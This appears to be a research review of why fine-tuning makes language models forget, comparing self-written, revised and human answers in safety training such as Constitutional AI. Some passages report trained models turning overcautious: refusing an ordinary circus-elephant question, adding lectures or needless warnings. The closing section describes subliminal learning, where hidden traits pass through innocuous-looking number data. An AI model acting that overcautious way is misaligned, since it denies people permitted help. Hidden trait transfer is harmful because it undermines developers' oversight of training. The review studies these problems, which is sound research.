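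Forgetting followed a single curve for all the methods when the researchers plotted it against D(old model‖new model), measured on the new task. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For D(new model‖old model), R² was 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave much lower values, from 0.34 to 0.58, as did measures of change in the network's internal activity, at 0.52 and 0.55.

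In the language models, D(old‖new) gave a weaker fit, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a still weaker relationship in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across models, methods and datasets. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

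### The best possible labels

If the divergence determines forgetting, supervised fine-tuning on the closest correct answers should beat reinforcement learning. The parity task is simple enough to test this. As in the earlier examples of filtering, the closest correct distribution is the network's own distribution, restricted to digits of the right parity and rescaled.

Shenfeld and colleagues sampled labels from the closest distribution and trained on them. The result was the best trade-off in the experiment, with less forgetting than under reinforcement learning. (Their appendix defines this distribution by minimising the divergence with the old model first. Taken literally, that divergence is infinite for any fully correct labelling if the old model gives even a small probability to a wrong digit. Counting only the correct digits leads to the same rescaled probabilities.)

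In another test, a network was fine-tuned on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it learned as much and forgot as much as that network had. So in the toy task, the choice of answers mattered, not the training algorithm. The paper's language-model experiments include neither test.

A further experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also learns from wrong answers. The researchers compared four methods, which trained with or without wrong answers and used either the model's current samples or a fixed set from elsewhere. Both methods that used current samples caused less forgetting. One of them was supervised fine-tuning on only the correct answers from those samples.

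### Why safety training is a harder case

D(old‖new) measures how far the trained model is from the original model, not how far the training data are from it. Data close to the original model therefore help only if they lead training to end nearby. For harmful requests, successful training can't end nearby. If a model complies 95% of the time before training and 5% afterwards, the change in how often it complies contributes 2.7 nats. The contribution is 4.2 nats if it complies 1% of the time afterwards, and 6.4 nats at 0.1%. The shift grows as the model becomes safer, however the training responses are worded.

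If forgetting depended only on the divergence on the new task, the safest models would forget the most. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this prediction, since the model was already willing to attempt their language tasks. The prediction seems unlikely to hold in general, because a model could completely change its answers to burglary questions and still answer ordinary questions as before.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a related objection. Limiting a model's drift on the new task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data. The paper proves a bound that uses the old task's prompts instead:

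$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average D(old‖new) per token on the old task. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points for 100-token responses and about 32 points for 1,000-token responses. The guarantee is weak for long answers, but it implies that after safety training a developer should measure the shift on ordinary requests, which can be checked separately from the intended shift on harmful ones.

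Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task damages old abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for one in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by measuring how fine-tuning affects circuits, groups of components that perform a computation together. On science questions, supervised fine-tuning learned faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted the existing circuits more. The paper suggests that how well circuits are preserved may explain some of the forgetting that output divergence does not predict.

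### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

The derivation at the start suggests testing whether unlikely tokens cause forgetting by keeping the human answers but not training on those tokens. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried this on programming and maths problems in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They removed from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4. This excluded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

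They compared this masking with training on the full human-written answers, on the model's rewordings of them, and on correct answers the model wrote itself. The table shows the average relative change on tasks outside the training data.

| Model and training task | Human answers | Reworded by the model | Self-written | Human answers, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7% | −5.3% | +3.1% | −0.2% |
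| Llama 3 8B, maths | −14.1% | −1.1% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2% | −3.2% | −8.1% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, maths | −36.7% | −14.1% | −1.7% | −2.9% |

Llama's worst loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 72.6% to 18.5% after training on human-written programs. With masking, accuracy was 75.4%. Masked human answers preserved the models' other abilities about as well as self-written ones, and they took minutes to prepare instead of many hours.

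The results don't fit the simplest version of the gradient argument, though. When Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of the tokens for Gemma, the performance loss on other tasks shrank from 38.2% to 8.6%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on masking unlikely tokens in particular. Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below one in a thousand reduced the loss to 2.9%. Each of those tokens gives a push of almost exactly 1, barely more than the push from a token with a probability of 0.05, so the size of the push can't be what makes them so harmful. Perhaps the same formatting oddities recur across answers and keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

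The size of the weight change doesn't explain forgetting any better. Gemma's weights moved slightly further when it trained on its own rewordings of the programming answers than on the originals, yet it forgot far less. This agrees with the weak results for weight change in the parity task.

Much of the damage also came from the training settings. Fine-tuning on the human programs made both models worse at programming itself, which suggests that the training was too aggressive. Reducing Llama's learning rate (the setting that scales each step) from 0.00002 to 0.0000001 cut its loss of performance on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% and slightly improved its programming. Masking still did better at the lower rate, but by a few percentage points instead of 35. Comparing human-written and self-written answers at a single learning rate can therefore exaggerate the difference.

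Masking unlikely tokens would be a poor way to teach refusal, because some of them carry the behaviour being taught and not just style. In the invented 40-token refusal from the previous section, masking would remove the three tokens that commit the answer to declining, each of which has a loss of 5 nats, or a probability of about 0.007. If the other 37 tokens are in the model's own wording, they have a probability of about 0.5 and would stay, so the model would practise continuing a refusal but never learn to start one. If they are in the person's wording, they have an average loss of 2 nats, or a probability of about 0.14, and masking would remove most or all of them too.

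### Replaying the model's own text

Instead of changing the new answers, a developer can mix in reminders of the old behaviour. This is called replay, and it usually needs stored data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model write the reminders. Before fine-tuning, they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. They then minimised the ordinary loss on the new task plus a penalty on the replayed text:

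$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\, D(\text{old model} \,\|\, \text{new model})$$

Training on the sampled text with the ordinary loss has the same average gradient as this penalty. That gradient is zero at the start, as derived earlier. Once training on the new task has changed the model's output distribution, the samples no longer match it, and training on them moves the model back toward the old one. Calculating the penalty from the old model's full set of token probabilities gives the same average gradient with less noise.

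A tiny model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks, such as adding and sorting digits, one after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but with replay it forgot nothing. In a more realistic test, the researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it generated passages resembling pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical trial report. The penalty almost eliminated the decline on general knowledge and science questions. But when they trained with the ordinary loss on another developer's pretraining text, the model forgot more than it did without any replay, perhaps because it had to learn another distribution.

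Replay does not always prevent forgetting. A model with 6 million parameters that had seen 17,000 tokens of text per parameter could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English, though the same kind of model could after only 20 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues conclude that a small model with little spare capacity has to overwrite something. They mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters and mostly studied a single new task, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in large assistants.

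These findings weaken the case for using self-revised answers to protect against forgetting. If replay works as well in large models, a developer could train on human demonstrations and preserve the model's other abilities by adding text the model wrote. InstructGPT's developers did something similar when they mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning. The unrevised helpfulness answers in Constitutional AI resemble replay but don't qualify, because the pretrained model trained on them didn't write them.

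### Self-written answers that still did damage

Even a model that trains only on its own answers can lose something valuable. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study with Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The student wrote answers without guidance, and the teacher was the same model with a safety constitution in its prompt. Training minimised D(student‖teacher) token by token on these answers, so the student never had to imitate an answer from outside.

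The trained model's safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But judges found it more helpful than the original model only 25.0% of the time on one set of questions and 21.6% on another. Its answers also became shorter and more alike. When asked about the training of circus elephants, the original model described the methods and the ethical objections to them, while the trained model opened with a refusal and a general condemnation.

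Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher, which became brief and cautious with the constitution in its prompt. Training strengthened this tendency by minimising the divergence with the student's distribution as the first argument, which lets the student rely on a few safe, formulaic responses. Adding the divergence with the arguments reversed at uncertain tokens raised the helpfulness win rate on the first set to 45.9%, but the safety win rate there was 50.8%, barely above the original model's. In terms of the earlier equation, brevity was part of the difference between $R$ and $M$, so the student learned it along with the caution. Revisions could teach the same habit if the generator shortens its answers whenever a principle mentions harm.

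### No direct comparison

The 2022 paper did not compare revisions with human-written answers to the same harmful requests, and neither did any of the studies above. The comparison still seems to be missing from published work on forgetting, though the search for it was not exhaustive.

The closest experiment is the main one by Lee and colleagues. They took the prompts from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset with answers from a larger model, and had the model being trained write new answers. The failure rate below is an average of harmful answers on three tests and needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. The reasoning score is an average of four maths and science tests.

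| Training answers | Qwen3-0.6B, failures | Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B, failures | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.2% | 45.0% | 35.3% | 64.9% |
| SafeChain, larger model | 45.3% | 39.9% | 37.6% | 60.9% |
| STAR-1, larger model | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.6% | 65.0% |
| Self-written | 29.7% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 64.4% |

On the same prompts, training on the self-written answers made both models much safer than training on SafeChain's answers did, and it reduced their reasoning ability less. But the SafeChain answers also left the larger of the two models slightly less safe than before, so the two sets of answers differ in more than their closeness to the model's own writing. The text of STAR-1, which has its own set of about 1,000 prompts, was far less familiar to Qwen3-1.7B than the self-written answers, yet training on it did not lower that model's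 reasoning score. The smaller model did lose about three points. For Qwen3-4B, even SafeChain lowered the score by only half a point. Lee and colleagues caution that divergence alone does not determine how well a model performs after training.

This experiment did not use critiques, revisions or human writers. A direct test would involve training one copy of a model on revisions and another on human-written answers. It would have to compare the two copies at the same level of harmlessness, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less too. It would also need several learning rates, separate measurements of D(old‖new) on harmful and ordinary requests, and a third copy trained on the human answers with self-generated replay. If the third copy forgot no more than the one trained on revisions, forgetting would not be a reason for a developer who could afford human writers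 to avoid using them.

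## Is a fixed set of self-written answers enough?

Bai and colleagues generated all their revisions before training began. Training then changed the model, so even if the revisions matched its output distribution at the start, they might not have matched it later. Chen and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of a model's own answers caused severe forgetting, and that generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it. But Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models on fixed sets of self-written safety answers for three epochs with little harm to their reasoning. The age of the answers may matter less than how often the model is trained on the same few answers.

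### Old answers and repeated answers

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request half the time. A developer samples some answers, keeps the harmless ones and trains the model on them. Apart from the filtering, these answers are on-policy at the first training step. A few hundred steps later, they come from an earlier version of the model. If the current model has started to open its replies with a lecture, the dataset contains no reply that begins that way, so training on it can't teach the model how to get from the lecture to something useful.

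Old answers are not always a disadvantage. Marek and colleagues' replay method works because the old text stays the same while the model changes. In principle, unlimited samples of the original model's harmless answers would also be an ideal training set, because they would lead the model to the harmless distribution closest to its original one.

A real dataset has only a few answers to each request. Suppose there are five, each 100 tokens long, with a loss of 0.5 nats per token. During the first epoch, each answer is new to the model, so the average update is the same as with unlimited samples. In later epochs, the model has already adjusted to these answers, and training pushes it towards reciting them. If it gave only these five answers, equally often, D(new model‖old model) would be 50 − ln 5, or 48.4 nats, compared with −ln 0.5, or 0.7 nats, for the closest harmless distribution. Nobody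 would train long enough to reach 48.4 nats, but each extra epoch moves the model towards it.

### Self-written answers and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-following Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks, with 10,000 to 13,000 prompts per task. The tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge; and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on competition maths and on two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

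The study compared three sources of training text. The first was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the second was the model itself before training, which answered each prompt five times. In both cases a program kept only the correct answers, and the model trained on them for two epochs. The third source was the model as it changed during training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

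For the two larger models, the table shows the gain on the target task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | Gain, 70B model's answers | Loss elsewhere | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
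| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's Countdown answers. It was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task. The score of zero probably means the model had started writing in the wrong format, not only that it had become less capable.

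Results for self-written answers are available in figures for the two smaller models. This table gives only the loss on other tasks.

| Model and target task | Own answers | 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
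| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the models' own answers caused more forgetting than GRPO in all six cases. It caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in only three, including both IFEval cases, so training on its own answers didn't reliably protect a model from forgetting. Distance from the original model doesn't explain the pattern either, because in four of the six cases the set of answers that led to the larger D(old model‖new model) caused less forgetting.

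The learning rate may have made these losses worse. Chen and colleagues trained the small models at 0.0001, 20 times the rate they used for the larger ones. When they reduced the rate to 0.00001, training on self-written answers caused less forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs.

They also looked for the part of GRPO that prevents forgetting. GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. They then tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. The models often learned less with it, but they forgot little. When trained on IFEval, Llama 8B gained nearly as much from REINFORCE as from GRPO (17.8 points) and lost 7.7 points on other tasks, compared with 27.8 after training on the larger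 model's answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues point out that REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's current correct answers. It therefore differs from training on a fixed set of self-written answers mainly in that the model keeps writing new answers during training.

### New answers for each epoch

Sampling at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested a compromise on IFEval and MMLU with the two Qwen models. At the start of each epoch, the current model answered the prompts again and a program discarded the wrong answers. The researchers repeated this until the model was at least as accurate on the target task as one trained on the 70B model's answers, and they found mild or no forgetting. Both kinds of fixed dataset caused severe forgetting after only two epochs.

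This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but it doesn't show why refreshing helps. In the first epoch, a fixed set and a refreshed set both consist of the original model's answers. They differ only from the second epoch on, when the refreshed answers come from a more recent version of the model and are also new to it. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw new answers from the *original* model in every epoch. If forgetting stayed low, the damage from fixed sets would come from repetition, and a developer could avoid it by generating more answers in advance.

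### A toy model with two modes

Chen and colleagues based their argument about models with one or many kinds of behaviour on a simple simulation in which each answer is a number. The ideal distribution has two peaks, or modes. The old mode, centred at −3, represents existing abilities and holds three quarters of the probability. The new mode, centred at 3.5, represents the new task and holds the rest. The researchers measured how much the trained distribution overlapped with each mode, on a scale from 0 to 1.

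They first gave the trained distribution a single mode, close to the old one. In the simulation of supervised fine-tuning, which drew training samples from the new mode, overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 by the time overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9. In the simulation of reinforcement learning, which drew samples from the trained distribution itself, overlap with the old mode fell slightly more, by 0.70. A single narrow mode can't cover both the old and new modes, so it loses overlap with one as it moves toward the other.

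The researchers then gave the trained distribution a second mode, centred at 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning now reduced the overlap with the old mode by 0.12, and at a lower learning rate it failed to learn the new mode. Reinforcement learning moved the second mode into place and left the old one largely intact. However, the second mode started only 3 units from its target, and when the researchers increased that distance to between 4 and 6 units, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

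The simulation explains the difference between reinforcement learning and outside data better than the difference between fixed and refreshed answers, because it has no condition with samples from the original distribution. It also gives supervised fine-tuning no samples from the old mode. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) cites a proof by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan that, in such a mixture, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. Adding some old data would prevent this. Unlike the simulation, a real model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so it can give more probability to refusing burglary requests without taking any from its answers about cooking.

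### When a fixed dataset works

A fixed dataset can work well if it comes from the right model. In the parity task in *RL's Razor*, a network trained on the outputs of another network that had been trained with reinforcement learning matched it in both learning and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found something similar with language models when they saved the answers GRPO generated during training and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models improved slightly less than models trained with GRPO and forgot slightly more.

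These results seem to conflict with the severe forgetting caused by training on a model's own fixed answers. The difference may be in how well the dataset represents the distribution it came from. Answers in the parity task are single digits, so a few thousand examples show almost exactly how often the network gives each one. Five paragraphs can't do that for all the ways a language model might answer a question. A single-digit answer also has no later tokens, so a network trained on fixed data can't make an early mistake and then have to continue from it.

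The answers saved from GRPO were long, so something else must explain their success. They came from a model that was improving, and probably included correct answers to prompts that the original model could not solve. If the original model solves a prompt 20% of the time, all five attempts fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the prompt drops out of the self-written dataset. The remaining prompts are mostly ones the model could already solve, and it may need a higher learning rate or more repetition to improve on the rest.

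If this is right, a fixed dataset should be enough when its answers are good, varied and close to what the model would generate. Researchers could test this by training on 5, 50 and 500 self-written answers per prompt for the same number of steps. Using the saved GRPO answers doesn't avoid the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because someone has to run it first to produce them.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

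On-policy self-distillation, which Wen and colleagues used in their pilot study, trains a model on its current answers without needing a reward. The student is the model answering a prompt without help, and the teacher is a copy of the model with extra guidance in its prompt. At each position in the student's answer, training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the teacher never has to write an answer itself.

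In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a demonstration as the guidance. They cite Constitutional AI as an earlier example of learning from a model given extra context, and note that such methods usually train the student on text the teacher generated.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a task about choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% with the right demonstration in its prompt. The model with a demonstration was 0.68 nats from the original model, measured as D(new model‖original model), compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. When one model learned three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with on-policy self-distillation but quickly lost them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

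The researchers then tested whether a fixed set of the teacher's answers would work as well as on-policy training. They trained one student to imitate the answers and another to match the teacher's full token probabilities on them. Both approaches worked better than training on the original demonstrations, but neither matched on-policy training. Unlike the experiments by Chen and colleagues, this comparison measured how well the student learned the new task, so it is weaker evidence about forgetting.

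On-policy self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model uses the guidance. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by four and seven points. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the method worked poorly when a model had to fundamentally change how it answered, for example by learning to reason at length first.

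A model that almost always complies with harmful requests might have the same difficulty. If its answer has already begun with instructions for a burglary, even a teacher with a constitution in its prompt may still assign the highest probability to further instructions. Most of the useful correction would then have to come in the first few tokens, whereas a written revision shows the model a complete alternative answer.

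Uemura and Suzuki offer a theoretical reason for the method's success. They treat reasoning as a route through a graph and give the teacher a hint that lists only the essential steps. Self-distillation then changes the model only at those steps, while supervised fine-tuning on complete routes changes every step and can overwrite routine ones that earlier tasks need. But the hint accounts for much of this difference. Supervised fine-tuning also draws new routes at each training step, with every correct route equally likely, so the routes are neither repeated nor typical of what the model would write. The result therefore provides little evidence about a fixed set of self-written answers. The theory also implies that a method that preserves the model's existing habits will preserve some of its errors.

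### Fixed safety answers for reasoning models

Lee and colleagues' experiments are closer to Constitutional AI because they teach models to refuse harmful requests. The models wrote the safety answers once, before training. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. The failure rate and reasoning score use the same averages as in the earlier comparison. The times for the fixed datasets include generating the answers.

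| Training method | Failures | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| Fixed self-written answers | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| Fixed self-written answers, with KL term | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

Training on the fixed answers lowered the model's reasoning score by one point, and adding the KL term removed that drop. For harmless requests, the term replaces ordinary imitation with D(old model‖new model), computed at each token of the old model's answers, much like the replay method of Marek and colleagues. It gave the lowest failure rate in the table and took less than a tenth of the time of on-policy self-distillation. These results favour anchoring the model's ordinary behaviour over refreshing the answers, though they cover just one very small model.

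Larger models did well even without the KL term. Qwen3-4B's failure rate fell from 22.6% to 5.1% after three epochs on fixed self-written answers, and its reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Qwen3-8B's reasoning score also rose, from 76.1% to 78.4%.

Several differences could explain why these models forgot so much less than those of Chen and colleagues. Lee and colleagues trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, which tends to limit forgetting. Their datasets also included the model's own answers to harmless requests, and they tested for forgetting only in maths and science. They acknowledge that their data become increasingly off-policy during training, and suggest that future work repeat the procedure with the improved model.

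The content of the answers made a large difference in some models. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed 44.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% with the reasoning included and 43.7% before any training. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the reasoning, but its score on the reasoning tests fell by two points.

### An early company result with a constitution

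Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) compares fixed and current answers using a constitution, though it is an early result from an AI infrastructure company. The researchers shortened Claude's constitution, trained Qwen3-4B on safety prompts, and then asked the model 50 nonsensical questions on unrelated subjects to see whether it would object to the false premises.

On-policy self-distillation, with the constitution in the teacher's prompt, made the model object more often, but training on answers written by the same teacher did not. In another version, which resembled critique and revision, the 4B model judged and rewrote its own answers for up to three rounds before training on them. That didn't improve on the original model either. Reinforcement learning used the model's current answers and also brought no improvement, so using current answers was not enough by itself. Baseten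 suggests that a model also needs guidance on each token, which reinforcement learning with a single score per answer does not provide.

Fifty questions are too few for firm conclusions, since a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The test measured whether training on safety prompts carried over to a different kind of question, not how well the model handled harmful requests or how much it forgot.

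### What this implies for SL-CAI

None of these experiments trained a pretrained model on critique-and-revision data, so any conclusion about SL-CAI is an inference. SL-CAI's revisions were off-policy from the start because a different model, the generator, wrote them. If anything, the mismatch shrank during training as the pretrained model learned to write like the generator. The original procedure therefore lacked the main advantage of self-written answers, and having the generator write new revisions would not have restored it.

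Training for one epoch probably helped, because the model saw each revision only once. But the dataset contained four revisions for each request, and later revisions sometimes copied most of an earlier one, so for those requests the model saw nearly the same answer up to four times. The epoch was also long. A million responses in batches of 1,024 make about 980 training steps, compared with at most about 500 for an epoch on self-written answers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Even if the generator and the trained model had been the same, the revisions used at the end of training would have come from a considerably earlier version of the model.

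The reinforcement learning that followed used SL-CAI's own current answers, so the supervised data did not have to produce the finished behaviour and may only have needed to make harmless answers common. In the two-mode simulation, reinforcement learning forgot less when the second mode started near its target, and the revisions may similarly have brought SL-CAI closer to its target. But later on-policy training can't be relied on to repair earlier damage. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to restore a fine-tuned model's lost abilities by training it to match the original model on general prompts, and recovered only some of them.

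Refreshing the answers would make more sense when a model trains on its own revisions for several epochs. With Bai and colleagues' 182,831 harmful prompts and four rounds of revision, each refresh would require about 1.6 million drafts, critiques and revisions in total. Refreshing could also let small habits build up over epochs, as they can over rounds of revision. Suppose the procedure adds a needless warning to 10% of the answers that lack one. A model that fully learns from a fixed set would then give the warning 10% of the time, but one that revises and fully learns from its own new answers in each of five epochs would give it 41% of the time.

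## Which flaws does a model inherit from its own revisions?

A model trained on revised answers can inherit a flaw in three ways. It can copy a visible habit, such as ending every reply with an emoji. It can learn a mistake that the critique missed. It can also pick up a trait of the model that wrote the answers, even if the answers never mention that trait. The model will inevitably copy some visible habits, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the target. The transfer of hidden traits is much more speculative, since most of the experiments used lists of numbers and researchers disagree about when it occurs.

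### Visible habits

Suppose 60% of the revisions open with the same stock phrase. A model that learns these proportions exactly will open 60% of its own replies that way at temperature 1. Because most of the revisions use the phrase, lowering the temperature makes it more common, and always picking the most likely token could raise its share to 100%.

In Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a visible habit may have become excessive. Zhang first fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, so that it could hold a conversation. The model then answered harmful requests from Anthropic's public data, criticised its answers and revised them. Zhang used 10,000 of the roughly 11,000 resulting conversations for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then answered harmful requests twice each, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang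 used 5,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaced the reinforcement learning in the original method.

The results compare the finished model with the Alpaca-trained one. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and MT-Bench is a two-turn conversation test scored from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
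| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

(The paper's abstract attributes the attack figures to MT-Bench, apparently by mistake.)

Zhang attributes the lower MT-Bench average to the model's refusal to answer some toxic questions. But MT-Bench measures ordinary conversation, and about four fifths of the drop came in the second turn. Repetition could explain the drop at least as well. The finished model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. If its first answer ends in such a loop, the loop is in the context when the model writes its second.

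A small increase in the probability that a model adds another polite closing sentence can turn the habit into a loop. If the model writes another with probability $q$ after each closing sentence, the average number of closing sentences is $1/(1-q)$, which is 2 when $q$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Repetition also tends to make further repetition more likely, since a sentence that has already appeared three times is easy to predict a fourth time.

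Zhang attributes the loops to the repeated emojis in many of the revisions, and thinks the small model learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences. That is plausible, but no experiment isolated the cause. Zhang saw the loops in the model after DPO and did not report whether they were already there after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang also did not train a second model on revisions without emojis.

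DPO could have caused the loops by itself. It raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so if GPT-4o usually picked the politer of two answers, DPO would have made pleasantries more likely whether or not the revisions contained emojis. The 52B model in the original work may have escaped the problem because its revisions had no strings of emojis to copy, though Zhang suggests that its size was the reason.

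### Cleaning the revisions

In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Zhang tried the remedy the earlier paper had proposed. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to delete repeated sentences, surplus sign-offs, emojis, stray non-English characters and endings cut off mid-sentence. Zhang instructed the model to keep the meaning of each answer, leave refusals exactly as strong as they were, and add nothing.

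Zhang cleaned the revisions before supervised fine-tuning and the response pairs before GPT-4o judged them, about 22,000 responses in total. Zhang reasoned that a small model might still produce some repetition after training on clean revisions, and that DPO could then teach the model to repeat itself again.

The training statistics looked healthy. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its predictions are, fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. A much steeper fall might be expected in a model that would end up repeating itself endlessly.

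Zhang calls the run "collapse-free", which is a stronger claim than these statistics support. They measure how the model scored prepared text, but the loops in the earlier project appeared in text the model wrote. Zhang prepared the obvious tests, including one that counts answers whose last sentence repeats an earlier one, but did not run them. Zhang also did no matching run on uncleaned data, and the new preference set was almost twice as large as the old one. The cleaned data and trained models are public, so someone else could make the missing comparison fairly easily.

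A model's own revisions may not be close to what it would already write. The supervised training loss started at about 2.06, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.8. Lee and colleagues measured a much lower perplexity, 1.55, for safety answers that a model wrote itself. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o-mini had edited the revisions, the models and sampling settings differed, and the loss may include the users' words as well as the answers.

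### Mistakes that survive the critique

This kind of cleaning removes extraneous text but doesn't correct mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to preserve the meaning of each answer, so it would leave a false statement in a revision unchanged.

An example from Zhang's first paper shows how narrow a critique can be. A user asked which bank robbers had been the most effective over the years and got away with it. The draft listed John Dillinger first, although federal agents shot him dead in 1934. The critique, prompted by a principle about offensive or harmful content, found nothing offensive but objected that the question came close to glorifying crime. It missed the error about Dillinger, which stayed out of the training data only because the revision replaced the whole list with a reminder that robbery is serious.

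The critique also added a flaw here. The user had asked about the history of crime, and the training example now teaches the model to answer such a question with a lecture. A filter for repeated text would not catch the lecture, and the loss treats it like any other target. Critiques were often inaccurate at 52 billion parameters too, so a larger generator does not guarantee accurate critiques. It is hard to say how often such mistakes get through, because neither Zhang nor Bai and colleagues counted factual errors or needless objections in the revisions.

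### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model could acquire another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model had written. They called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely repeat the procedure. They instruct a teacher model to love cats and let that love show in its answers, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any completion that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining completions. They then ask the student 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

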